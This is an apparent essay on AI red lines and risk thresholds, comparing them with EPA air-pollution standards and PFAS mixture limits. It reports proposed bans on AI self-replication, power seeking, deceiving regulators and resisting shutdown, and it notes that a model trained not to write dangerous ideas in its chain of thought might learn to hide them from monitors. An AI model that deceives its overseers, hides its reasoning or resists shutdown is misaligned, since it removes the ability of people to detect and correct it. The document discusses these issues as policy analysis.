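Most AI thresholds are triggers, which let work continue once the developer has added safeguards. A red line is a prohibition that applies whatever the safeguards, such as a ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. OpenAI's rule for Critical cyber capability is a trigger, because it halts development only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. Yet CeSIA and The Future Society's *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), an appeal to governments, treats it as a red line already in operation. The Seoul commitments similarly make an exception for risks that a developer has adequately mitigated.

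### What a line can forbid

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act forbids certain *uses* of AI, whatever model is behind them. Since February 2025, organisations in the EU may not, for example:

- score people on their social behaviour and then treat them badly in unrelated settings
- build facial recognition databases by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras
- infer the emotions of employees or students, except for medical or safety reasons
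- predict that someone will commit a crime from profiling alone

From 2 December 2026, the prohibitions also cover AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people who haven't consented.

These rules apply regardless of a model's capability, so nobody has to measure it. An employer that uses a crude old algorithm to read its workers' emotions breaks the law just as one using Astra would. Benefits do matter somewhat, since police may use live facial recognition in public for a few purposes, such as finding abduction victims or preventing a terrorist attack. But lawmakers weighed those benefits when they wrote the ban, and an employer can't get an exemption by showing that its system does more good than harm.

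Scientists from China and the West proposed lines on model *behaviour* in Beijing in March 2024, at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). According to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #13*, the 24 signatories included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five lines:

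- **Replication or improvement:** a system should be unable to make copies or better versions of itself unless people expressly approve and help.
- **Power seeking:** no system should take actions that unduly increase its power and influence.
- **Weapons:** no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
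- **Cyberattacks:** no system should be able to carry out, by itself, attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- **Deception:** no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception forbid an ability, so a model can cross them without harming anyone. Astra may already be over the cyber line, because the kind of attack behind its Critical rating could easily cause serious losses. That depends on whether a model still counts as "able" to attack when safeguards would stop it. If safeguards count, the red line becomes a trigger for requiring them instead of a ban. If they don't, the line forbids a model that OpenAI has already released.

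A red line could also forbid an *outcome*, such as an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of human control. Almost everyone would agree to that, but it doesn't tell developers what to do, and a regulator would discover a breach only after the disaster. Developers can't guarantee that their models will never contribute to a pandemic, so they have to decide how small a chance is acceptable, which makes the line a risk threshold again. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* gives detailed advice on preventing such outcomes but deliberately sets no red lines for them.

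### Why supporters want fixed lines

The Global Call, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asks governments to agree on international red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed, including Jakub Pachocki, the OpenAI chief scientist who now also wants limits on general capability. The organisers leave the choice of lines to scientists and diplomats. Their examples include AI control of nuclear weapons, mass surveillance, AI that poses as a human, and systems that can't be shut down immediately if people lose control of them.

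A fixed line is attractive partly because it is easy to state. A minister needs only one sentence to explain a ban on AI launching nuclear weapons, and the public would know what a breach looked like. To defend a limit of 0.01% on the added risk of a biological attack, the minister would have to explain a risk model and persuade people to trust whoever built it.

Supporters also think a fixed line is harder to bargain away. If a rule weighs risks against benefits, anyone who can offer a large enough benefit can argue for an exception. The Global Call cites a case from early 2026, when Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. The contract ruled out mass surveillance within the US and fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic refused to drop either limit. Over a thousand Google and OpenAI employees then signed a letter urging their own companies to keep the same limits.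 If Anthropic had promised only to keep the risks of surveillance below the benefits, the department could have claimed large national security benefits and kept the evidence secret.

Countries can also agree on a prohibition without agreeing on why they want it. The US and China would struggle to agree on how many privacy violations are as bad as one death, but they didn't need to settle that before their leaders agreed in 2024 that humans, rather than AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. The Global Call describes red lines as the "lowest common denominator" between states and points out that rivals concluded the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention during the Cold War. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, also reports that senior Chinese officials privately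 expressed enthusiasm about the Beijing proposals.

### How far governments have come

By the end of November 2026, governments had not reached the agreement that the campaign wanted. They came closest to a new prohibition with autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control. UN talks in Geneva ended on 21 November, when countries agreed to spend two more years developing a possible accord. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit such weapons. According to *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (Mother Jones, 2026), more than 120 countries took part and nearly 100 wanted binding rules quickly. The US, Israel and Russia objected, and the talks require every member state to agree.

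This counts against the claim that red lines suit states with different values. The US and Russia disagree about a lot, but they were on the same side in Geneva because both want to build these weapons. Neither the US nor China expects to gain from letting a machine start a nuclear war, so that line was easy to accept. The prospects for a red line therefore seem to depend mainly on whether powerful states want what it forbids. The lines that are easiest to agree on probably change behaviour least.

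Other initiatives in the autumn of 2026 avoided prohibitions. On 21 September, 22 leaders endorsed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It asks for mandatory testing before deployment and for UN members to explore a new international institution that would "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the text is not binding, specifies no thresholds, and lacks the signatures of the US, China, Britain and France.

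France hosted its own meeting on 9 November. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), participants promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Developers also promise to let qualified independent experts test their models and to set up ways of shutting them down, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). The shutdown promise resembles one of the Global Call's examples, but it is weaker than a ban on systems that can't be reliably shut down. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed, while Google and Meta did not. The text sets no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA, the French safety group that helps run the Global Call, complained that it is too weak.

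Two weeks later in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, as Xinhua reports in *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Even if they meet his deadline, the framework will come almost a year after the date proposed in the Global Call. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress may become politically feasible only after a crisis. If so, countries may not agree on red lines until after the first disaster that those lines were meant to prevent.

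A smaller group of countries could go ahead alone. The Global Call cites the Mine Ban Treaty, which middle powers and campaigners achieved without the largest military powers. Such a group couldn't control which AI models American or Chinese companies build, but it could restrict their sale in its own markets. IDAIS wants countries to make access to global markets depend on whether a developer's home country enforces the red lines. President Macron has made a similar suggestion about the principles of the Paris Call, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Such conditions would give companies a reason to comply but would do little about models a government builds for its own army.

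### Abilities without a clean edge

Much of the knowledge that helps someone make a biological weapon also helps someone make a vaccine. A model gets better at both gradually, and there is no point at which it turns from a medical tool into a weapon. The red lines in the Beijing statement have the same problem. All five except the one on replication use a word such as "unduly", "substantially", "serious" or "consistently", and someone has to decide how much each of those words allows. If a model raises a novice's chance of success from 1% to 2%, the chance has doubled but risen by only one percentage point, and it is unclear whether that increase is substantial.

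Red lines on how AI is used are often clearer, but they have ambiguous cases too. Mother Jones reports that many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine use AI to steer the last 500 metres to the target. A human has chosen the target, but may no longer be able to call off the attack if a civilian walks into view. Diplomats could reasonably disagree about whether that counts as human control.

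A supporter can reply that a line doesn't have to match a natural boundary. A speed limit of 50 km/h is useful even though 51 is barely more dangerous. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* similarly argues for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety. This reply is good where the line prohibits little of value, as with AI control of nuclear weapons. It is much less convincing for biology, where a line low enough to be safe might also prohibit models that could help cure diseases. A trigger would let vaccine researchers use such a model under strict controls.

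### Checking that nobody has crossed

A treaty is not much use if its members can't tell who is breaking it. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectorate, and secretly ran a huge weapons programme for years afterwards. The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, and the Global Call notes that they have overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. Limits on AI would be harder to check than a stockpile of nerve gas, which inspectors can weigh, because a model is a file that someone can copy, and a remotely piloted drone may need only new software to start choosing its own targets.

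Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. This is most plausible for large training runs, which are hard to hide because they need many chips and a lot of electricity. IDAIS wants governments to register models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds. Its red lines would therefore depend on these thresholds to identify which models to check.

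IDAIS also puts the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from a later meeting in Venice, calls for them to show this to their national authorities. With the burden on developers, a regulator that lacks inside knowledge can refuse permission without first finding a violation. But it is easier to show by testing that a model can copy itself than that it cannot, because test results give only a lower bound on ability. The Beijing signatories suggest quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, but nobody yet knows how to provide these for a frontier model's behaviour.

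Regulators can often tell whether someone has crossed a red line on how AI is used without inspecting the model. If a company scans its employees' faces for signs of boredom, some of them will probably find out and complain. Secret military uses are an exception.

### Lines that move when a model gets close

In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning is that a careful company that stops alone merely lets less careful ones set the pace. The obvious criticism is that a pledge to pause matters most in a close race, when pausing would set a company back the most. If three leading companies are level and each will pause only when well ahead, none will pause.

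The pledge was a trigger rather than a red line, since Anthropic could have resumed work after improving its safeguards. Still, a company that abandons a conditional pause under competitive pressure might abandon an absolute ban for the same reason. Anthropic did, however, keep its two restrictions on military use at around the same time, even though the Department of War threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk and then did so. The government also told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, which put far more business at risk than the $200 million contract. The prospect of large losses is therefore not always enough to make a company abandon a promise. One possible difference is that Anthropic could keep developing new models under the restrictions, whereas a pause would have stopped that work.

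Supporters of international red lines can cite the dropped pledge as evidence, since Anthropic would have had less reason to back out if a treaty had bound its competitors too. However, states also leave treaties when staying in them becomes riskier. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic countries accepted the Mine Ban Treaty when they felt safe. In 2025, they gave notice that they would leave because they feared Russia, which had never joined, and thought they might need mines.

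The EU's bans have held up better so far. When lawmakers amended the AI Act in 2026, they postponed the rules for high-risk systems but extended the list of prohibited practices. This is weak evidence that bans withstand lobbying, since few companies would openly oppose a ban on generating images of child abuse.

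## Air pollution standards and the harm that separate limits can miss

The EU's first AI bans took effect in February 2025, so it is too early to know how well they work. Air pollution law has a much longer record. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has limited the main air pollutants one at a time since the early 1970s, much as AI developers now limit dangerous capabilities, and its critics have had decades to find out what this approach misses.

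### Six pollutants, each with its own limits

The Clean Air Act requires EPA to set national ambient air quality standards (NAAQS) for a list of pollutants, currently six. EPA's *NAAQS Table* distinguishes primary standards, which protect public health, from secondary standards, which protect things like crops, buildings and visibility. The table below shows the primary limits, taken from J. J. Keller's *What are the National Ambient Air Quality Standards* and, for particles, from EPA's *Particle Pollution Designations for the 2024 Revised Annual PM2.5 NAAQS*.

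| Pollutant | Primary limits |
|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide | 9 parts per million over 8 hours; 35 over 1 hour |
| Lead | 0.15 micrograms per cubic metre (µg/m³) over 3 months |
| Nitrogen dioxide | 100 parts per billion (ppb) over 1 hour; 53 over a year |
| Ozone | 70 ppb over 8 hours |
| Particles | Fine: 9 µg/m³ over a year, 35 over 24 hours; coarse: 150 over 24 hours |
| Sulphur dioxide | 75 ppb over 1 hour |

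EPA follows the same steps for each pollutant, according to *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. EPA* (2026), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears challenges to these standards. EPA first reviews the latest science on the pollutant's harms, then sets a limit that is "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". It must review both the science and the limit at least every five years, with advice from an independent scientific committee, and must explain any important departure from that advice.

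Fine particles, often called soot, contribute to heart attacks and asthma. EPA kept the annual limit for them at 12 µg/m³ in 2020, then cut it to 9 in 2024 under a new president. New studies explain part of the change. Members of the scientific committee disagreed about the old limit in 2020, but at the next review they all thought 12 was too high.

The two administrations also summarised the evidence differently. Each study reports the average pollution level in the places it covers. In 2020, EPA gave weight to the mean of those averages, 13.5, which is above the old limit. In 2024, it looked at the lowest average in the key US studies, 9.3, and set the limit just below that. Better data may not settle where an AI threshold belongs, because people can still disagree about how to summarise it.

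### Why EPA may not consider cost

In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that EPA may not consider cost when it sets these standards. The law requires EPA to protect public health and does not mention cost. According to the summary of the ruling in Pepperdine University's *Constitutional Law Cases*, cost could easily cancel out the health findings, so Congress would have mentioned cost if it had wanted EPA to consider it.

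According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Upholds EPA Standard-Setting Under the Clean Air Act*, industry argued that cost was a health issue because a very strict limit might close whole industries and damage the health of workers who lost their income. The Court rejected this argument too. States can consider cost later, when they decide how to meet the limits, and EPA can consider practical difficulties when it enforces them.

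Economists have criticised this arrangement, and Resources' *Clean Air* asks how disproportionate a burden society is willing to bear for it. The Supreme Court accepted that ozone and particles do some harm at any concentration above zero. If cost doesn't count, it is therefore hard to explain why the limit for fine particles should be 9 micrograms per cubic metre rather than 5. In practice, EPA sets limits roughly at the lowest concentrations for which it has evidence of harm, so the limit depends partly on which places scientists have studied. This procedure doesn't ensure that the six pollutants' limits are equally strict.

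### The fine-particle limit in 2026

In November 2025, EPA, under the second Trump administration, asked the D.C. Circuit to strike down the agency's own 2024 limit. *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that EPA had expected the limit to prevent 4,500 premature deaths. An EPA spokeswoman now objected that it would cost Americans "hundreds of millions, if not billions of dollars". *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard* (Vargas, 2026) points out that a court order would have let EPA avoid the public procedure for repealing a rule. The court unanimously refused EPA's request on 26 June 2026.

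Business groups and 25 states then asked the Supreme Court to review the decision, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Urges Supreme Court Review of EPA’s Air Rule* (2026). *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling* (Jones, 2026) reports that on 17 November the petitions were still pending and the limit was in force.

The limit has little practical effect until EPA decides which areas exceed it, because states don't have to write cleanup plans for those areas until then. EPA missed its deadline for that decision. Wright (2026), in *PM2.5/Clean Air Act*, reports that a federal court in California ordered EPA to finish by 6 February 2027. Lotshaw (2026), in *EPA Appeals Order To Determine Soot Standard Compliance*, reports that EPA is appealing. On 2 October, EPA still announced how it intends to classify areas, but said it didn't think the standard should be implemented.

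Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause by publishing a new policy. EPA has so far been unable to drop the fine-particle limit, even with the president's support, because the limit is in a formal rule that others can defend in court.

### Why EPA limits pollutants separately

EPA can defend a limit on one pollutant by pointing to studies of that pollutant, as it did with the 9.3 figure. To defend a limit on a mixture, it would also need to know how the pollutants interact. Six pollutants form 15 pairs and 20 groups of three, and a combination might be more harmful at some concentrations than at others. The Clean Air Act requires EPA's scientific reviews to cover such interactions as far as practicable, but EPA still sets a separate limit for each pollutant.

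Separate limits are also easier to enforce. If a county's air contains 10 µg/m³ of fine particles, officials know which pollutant is too high and by how much, and they can look for its sources. They may still argue about the measurement. Jones reports that a type of monitor common in the south and east of the country may read too high, and that states can ask EPA to exclude biased data. Excluding it could bring a county just above the limit back within it.

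### Why scientists want to manage pollutants together

In *Air Quality Management in the United States* (2004), the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, recommended that the EPA move from managing one pollutant at a time to managing several together according to the risk they pose. Dominici and colleagues (2010) made the scientific case for this approach in *Protecting Human Health From Air Pollution*. People always breathe a mixture, but most studies try to isolate the effect of one pollutant by adjusting for the others, which is difficult when pollutants rise and fall together. If heavy traffic raises both nitrogen dioxide and soot, researchers may attribute to one the deaths that the other caused.

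There are also practical reasons to consider pollutants together. A diesel engine emits soot, nitrogen oxides and toxic gases, so a regulator who considers only soot may choose a filter when a cleaner engine would reduce all three. Reducing one pollutant can also increase another. Nitric oxide in exhaust destroys ozone, so cutting traffic emissions can raise ozone levels in a city centre while lowering them further away.

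Dominici and colleagues agreed that a multipollutant approach was desirable, but they described its challenges as vast.

### The Detroit comparison

In *A multi–pollutant, risk–based approach to air quality management* (2010), Wesson, Fann and colleagues at the EPA used computer models of Detroit to test the National Research Council's advice. They projected the area's emissions to 2020 and compared two plans. The first imitated normal practice, with controls chosen separately for fine particles and ozone, largely on cost, to lower readings at official monitors. The second had to lower those readings at least as much and also reduce people's exposure to fine particles, ozone and several toxic pollutants, especially in densely populated areas.

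| | Separate controls | Joint plan |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $56 million | $66 million |
| Value of health benefits | $1.1 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Early adult deaths avoided, from two estimates of how deadly fine particles are | 59 or 150 | 130 or 320 |
| Fine particles at the Dearborn monitor (18.6 µg/m³ with neither plan) | 15.6 µg/m³ | 13.3 µg/m³ |
| Cut in fine-particle emissions | 1,747 tons | 3,183 tons |
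| Cut in sulphur dioxide emissions | 10,297 tons | 2,429 tons |

The joint plan cost $10 million more and produced an extra $1.3 billion in benefits. It also did better by the first plan's standard, since only the joint plan brought the Dearborn monitor below the study's annual fine-particle limit of 15 µg/m³. The joint plan relied more on controlling dust from metal plants, which also reduced emissions of manganese, a metal that can damage the nervous system. About 70% fewer people would have been exposed to potentially harmful levels. The two plans had about the same effect on cancer risk, because neither concentrated on cadmium and benzene, the main causes.

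To compare the plans, Wesson and colleagues had to put a dollar value on a death, and used $5.5 million in 2000 prices. EPA can therefore use a common unit to choose how to meet the limits, although it can't consider costs when setting them.

These results are weaker evidence for managing pollutants together than they first appear. Ozone accounted for only $2.1 million of the joint plan's $2.4 billion in benefits, and nearly all the rest came from fine particles. Wesson and colleagues tried to keep the total emission cuts similar, but the joint plan cut direct emissions of fine particles by 82% more and sulphur dioxide by 76% less. Much of the gain probably came from reducing soot near people's homes. A planner considering only fine particles could have found many of the same measures by aiming to save lives rather than to lower readings at a few monitors.

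In a follow-up study, Fann, Roman and colleagues (2011) found that the joint plan also reduced inequality in the risk from fine particles. The total number of deaths avoided would not have shown this.

### The joint standard that EPA rejected

The Detroit planners kept a separate limit for each pollutant. EPA came closer to a combined limit when it considered how to protect lakes and streams from acid. This should have been an easy case, because nitrogen oxides and sulphur oxides both cause acid damage, so their effects can be measured in the same unit.

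EPA's staff designed an index that took the amount of acid a region's soil and water could neutralise and subtracted the acid from air pollution. Suppose a region can neutralise 100 units, ammonia uses up 20, and EPA wants 30 left in reserve. Nitrogen and sulphur oxides may then use up the remaining 50 in any proportion. If another region has more limestone and can neutralise 200 units, it could accept 150 from the two pollutants, given the same ammonia and reserve. One national standard would thus have allowed different amounts of pollution in different places.

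EPA concluded that its existing limits did not protect sensitive waters from acid. But in 2012 it kept them and declined to adopt the index, because it was too uncertain about the numbers the index would need for each region. Environmental groups sued, arguing that EPA could not keep limits it considered inadequate. The D.C. Circuit sided with EPA in *Center for Biological Diversity v. EPA* (2014), ruling that the agency didn't have to adopt a standard when it couldn't make a reasoned judgement about the right level.

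In December 2024, EPA instead set a new secondary limit for sulphur dioxide alone, an annual average of 10 ppb. The delay had left lakes without this protection for 12 years. EPA was entitled to reject a formula it didn't trust, but it could have tightened the separate limits much sooner while it worked on a better formula.

### One day's air under two indices

Governments also use indices to tell the public how bad the air is on a given day. The US Air Quality Index reports only the worst pollutant, while Canada's Air Quality Health Index adds three pollutants together.

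Suppose a city's air contains 30 µg/m³ of fine particles, 60 ppb of ozone and 40 ppb of nitrogen dioxide all day. The US index converts each concentration to a common scale, on which 100 roughly matches the short-term legal limit. For fine particles, concentrations from 9.1 to 35.4 µg/m³ correspond to scores from 51 to 100, so the score is:

51 + 49 × (30 − 9.1) / (35.4 − 9.1) = 90

Ozone scores 67 and nitrogen dioxide 38. The city reports the highest score, 90, which counts as "moderate". It would report the same number if the air contained no ozone or nitrogen dioxide.

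The Canadian index estimates how much each pollutant increases the number of deaths that day, adds the increases and rescales the total:

(1000 / 10.4) × [(e^(0.000871 × NO₂) − 1) + (e^(0.000537 × O₃) − 1) + (e^(0.000487 × PM2.5) − 1)]

Nitrogen dioxide (NO₂) contributes 3.4 points, ozone (O₃) 3.1 and fine particles (PM2.5) 1.4. The total rounds to 8, which counts as "high" risk. Fine particles alone determine the US score, but they contribute least to the Canadian one.

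The table compares this day with two others.

| | City day | Day with little traffic | Day of wildfire smoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine particles | 30 µg/m³ | 30 µg/m³ | 100 µg/m³ |
| Ozone | 60 ppb | 20 ppb | 20 ppb |
| Nitrogen dioxide | 40 ppb | 5 ppb | 5 ppb |
| US index | 90 (moderate) | 90 (moderate) | 182 (unhealthy) |
| Canadian index | 8 (high) | 3 (low) | 6 (moderate) |

The US index gives the first two days the same score, although the air is clearly worse on the first. But the Canadian index rates the smoky day as less dangerous than the city day, even though the smoky day's fine-particle level is nearly three times the daily limit. To avoid understating the danger of smoke, British Columbia also calculates a score from fine particles alone and reports the higher of the two, which would be 10 on the smoky day.

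The Canadian sum isn't necessarily more accurate. If nitrogen dioxide and soot come from the same traffic, researchers may attribute some deaths to both, and adding the two effects would count those deaths twice.

### What AI regulators could borrow

Like the Detroit planners, an AI developer could keep a threshold for each category of harm but consider all the categories together when choosing safeguards. Better protection against theft of a model's weights reduces the risk of both cyber and biological attacks, so a team that considers only one of those risks will undervalue that protection. Some safeguards might also increase the risk in another category. For example, if a developer trains a model not to write down dangerous ideas in its chain of thought, the model might learn to hide them, which would make a loss of control harder to detect.

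AI regulators could also ignore cost when they set a threshold and consider it only when they choose safeguards. But they couldn't set the threshold at the level below which evidence of harm is lacking, as EPA does. EPA can do this because it has studies of deaths at pollution levels close to its limit. There is almost no such evidence for the worst AI harms, and a regulator that waited for it would allow nearly everything until after a disaster.

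Five years between reviews would be far too long for AI, since OpenAI released GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 less than three years apart. A power like EPA's to revise a limit early, which the D.C. Circuit upheld in 2026, would be more useful, especially if an independent committee could publicly recommend a change.

The Canadian index would be harder to copy, because its weights come from records of daily deaths in cities with varying levels of pollution. Attackers, unlike pollutants, can also respond to safeguards. If a developer makes its model useless for cyberattacks, some would-be attackers may turn to biological attacks instead. For deliberate misuse, the least protected category may therefore matter more than the total, which favours an index based on the worst result. A sum makes more sense for accidents, since nobody chooses which one will happen.

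## Chemical mixtures and how separate limits can be added up

Toxicologists often lack records like those behind Canada's air index, but they can add up exposures to different chemicals using only a safe dose for each one.

Dividing a person's exposure to a chemical by its safe dose gives the *hazard quotient*. A quotient of 0.5 means the person gets half the safe dose. Adding the quotients for every chemical in a mixture gives the *hazard index*, and an index above 1 is a cause for concern. Each quotient is a fraction of a limit, so the units cancel. An AI regulator could in principle do the same with its thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons, without first choosing a common unit of harm.

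### Four chemicals in drinking water

In April 2024, EPA wrote a hazard index for four PFAS into US law. PFAS are a family of thousands of long-lasting industrial chemicals used in products such as stain repellents and firefighting foam. EPA's *PFAS National Primary Drinking Water Regulation* (2024) gives the safe doses and the animal studies behind them. A nanogram (ng) is a billionth of a gram.

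| Chemical | Harm used to set the safe dose | Safe dose per kg of body weight per day | Safe level in water |
|---|---|---|---|
| PFHxS | Thyroid changes in male rats | 2 ng | 10 ng per litre |
| PFNA | Poor growth and delayed development in young mice | 3 ng | 10 ng per litre |
| HFPO-DA (GenX) | Liver damage in female mice | 3 ng | 10 ng per litre |
| PFBS | Low thyroid hormone in newborn mice | 300 ng | 2,000 ng per litre |

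To turn a safe dose into a safe level in drinking water, EPA considered someone who drinks a lot of water. For PFHxS, it assumed 0.034 litres a day per kilogram of body weight, or about 2.4 litres for a 70-kilogram person. If water were the only source of PFHxS, that person could safely drink water containing 2 / 0.034 = 59 ng per litre. But people also take in PFAS in other ways, so EPA let water supply only a fifth of the safe dose. That gives about 12 ng per litre, which rounds to 10.

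The first three chemicals also have their own legal limits, equal to their safe levels. PFBS has no limit of its own and counts only as part of a mixture.

Suppose a town's water contains 3 ng of PFHxS, 4 of PFNA, 5 of HFPO-DA and 100 of PFBS per litre. Every chemical is at or below half its safe level, but the index is above 1:

3/10 + 4/10 + 5/10 + 100/2,000 = 1.25

The town would still be within the law, because water companies average the index over four quarters and round the average to one digit, so 1.25 becomes 1. EPA's *Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances Hazard Index* (2024), a guide for water companies, gives a similar example in which an average of 1.3375 passes.

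Water violates the combined limit only if its index averages at least 1.5. EPA's *Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances* (2024), a guide to the rounding rules, gives the example of water that contains an average of 6.5 ng of PFHxS, 4 ng of PFNA, 5 ng of HFPO-DA and 5 ng of PFBS per litre. Its index is 1.5525, which rounds to 2, so the water violates the combined limit even though no chemical exceeds its own limit. Rounding therefore raises the effective limit by almost half, as it did for the FAA's combined limit on rocket launches. It also loosens the separate limits. In another of EPA's examples, water with an average of 14.5 ng of PFNA per litre complies with the limit of 10 ng.

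Laboratories can't measure very low concentrations reliably, so EPA counts results below a minimum as zero when it checks compliance. Water with 2.9 ng of PFHxS, 3.9 ng of PFNA and 4.9 ng of HFPO-DA per litre has an index of 1.17, but its official index is 0. This is unfortunate, because the index is meant to identify mixtures of small amounts.

EPA does use the low results to decide how often a company must test its water. If one chemical or the index reaches half its limit in the initial tests, the company must test for all the regulated PFAS every quarter.

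The index matters because EPA found that the four chemicals often appear together. For most pairs of regulated PFAS, the odds of finding one in a water system were more than ten times higher when the other had been found there. In the state data that EPA examined, mixtures with an index above 1 occurred in systems serving about 4.7 million people.

### The attempt to repeal the index

EPA has since tried to get rid of the index. In September 2025, it asked the D.C. Circuit to strike down the index and the separate limits for PFHxS, PFNA and HFPO-DA, according to *PFAS in Drinking Water*, a tracker from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program. The court refused in January 2026, and on 18 May EPA proposed to repeal the index and those limits itself. Jones (2026), in *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards*, reports that the proposal was still not final on 21 November, so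 the 2024 requirements remained in place. Water companies have until April 2029 to meet the limits.

EPA says its only aim is to correct an unlawful procedure, according to National Law Review's *EPA Proposes Changes to PFAS Drinking Water Rules* (2026). It doesn't claim that the chemicals are safe or that adding them up was a mistake. In 2023, EPA proposed the decision to regulate these chemicals and the limits themselves at the same time, and it argued in the 2024 rule that the law allowed this. It now says it should have completed the decision first, as the groups suing it contend. National Law Review's *D.C. Court Hears Arguments on PFAS Drinking Water Limits* reports that at the D.C. Circuit hearing on 18 September 2026, the judges repeatedly asked what harm proposing both at once had done, since opponents could still comment on the proposal. The article says the index may not survive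 anyway. If it is struck down on procedural grounds, that will be little evidence about whether the method is sound.

### Dose addition and independent action

The hazard index depends on an assumption called *dose addition*, which treats the chemicals in a mixture as stronger or weaker versions of one another. If 10 milligrams of chemical A have the same effect as 20 milligrams of chemical B, then half of each dose taken together (5 milligrams of A and 10 of B) should also have that effect.

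Dose addition must be true if A and B are the same chemical. If someone divides a harmful dose of a poison among eight glasses, each glass may be harmless, but a person who drinks all eight gets the whole dose. Toxicologists have to find out whether doses of eight *different* chemicals can add up in the same way.

The main alternative is *independent action*, in which each chemical causes harm in its own way, unaffected by the others. If A alone would harm 10% of people and B alone would harm 20%, then 90% escape harm from A, and 80% of those also escape harm from B. The mixture therefore harms 1 − (0.9 × 0.8) = 28%.

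The two assumptions differ most at low doses. If every chemical is truly harmless at its current dose, independent action predicts that the mixture is harmless too, while dose addition predicts that enough of these doses together will do harm.

Silva, Rajapakse and Kortenkamp tested this in *Something from "Nothing"* (2002). They used yeast cells modified to react to oestrogen, and eight chemicals that weakly imitate the hormone. The chemicals included bisphenol A, which is used in plastics, and genistein, which comes from soybeans. The researchers measured how strongly the yeast reacted to each chemical alone. They then mixed all eight, adjusting the amounts for each chemical's strength so that none would dominate, and kept each below the concentration that would cause 1% of the maximum reaction.

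If the chemicals had acted independently, the mixture could have caused at most 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%, of the maximum reaction. The yeast reacted much more strongly than independent action predicted, and dose addition predicted the results very well. Each chemical's concentration was too low for an ordinary test of that chemical alone to detect any effect.

The experiment was a favourable case for dose addition, because all eight chemicals act on the same receptor. Faust, Altenburger and colleagues (2003) tested the opposite case in *Joint algal toxicity of 16 dissimilarly acting chemicals is predictable by the concept of independent action*, exposing algae to 16 chemicals that each cause harm in a different way. Independent action predicted the mixture's toxicity accurately, while dose addition overestimated it by a factor of no more than about three. The mixture still had a clear effect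 when each chemical was at a level that would cause only 1% of the maximum effect alone, because 16 effects of 1% combine to about 15% even if they are independent.

A regulator who wrongly assumes dose addition will probably be somewhat too strict, but one who wrongly assumes independent action may miss most of the harm.

### Chemicals with a shared target

When chemicals clearly cause harm in the same way, toxicologists can do better than a hazard index. They choose a well-studied reference chemical and give each of the others a *relative potency factor*, which is its strength compared with the reference.

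For dioxins, which are toxic by-products of burning and industry, the reference chemical is the best-known one, TCDD. The World Health Organization's 2005 list gives the related chemical TCDF a factor of 0.1. Food with 2 picograms of TCDD and 10 of TCDF therefore counts as containing 2 + (10 × 0.1) = 3 picograms of TCDD, and a regulator can compare that total with a single limit.

EPA uses the same method for organophosphate pesticides, which block an enzyme that nerves need. Since 1996, US law has required the agency to consider the combined effect of pesticides that share a mechanism. EPA measures how strongly each organophosphate blocks the enzyme in rats' brains and compares it with the pesticide methamidophos.

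Potency factors are better grounded than hazard quotients because they compare how strongly the chemicals cause the same effect. A hazard quotient compares exposure with a limit, and the limit also reflects how cautious the regulator was. But potency factors require comparable data on a shared effect. EPA has no such data for combinations of the four PFAS. It knew of no study that tested them together, and the results of such a study would apply directly only to the proportions tested.

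### Objections to the PFAS index

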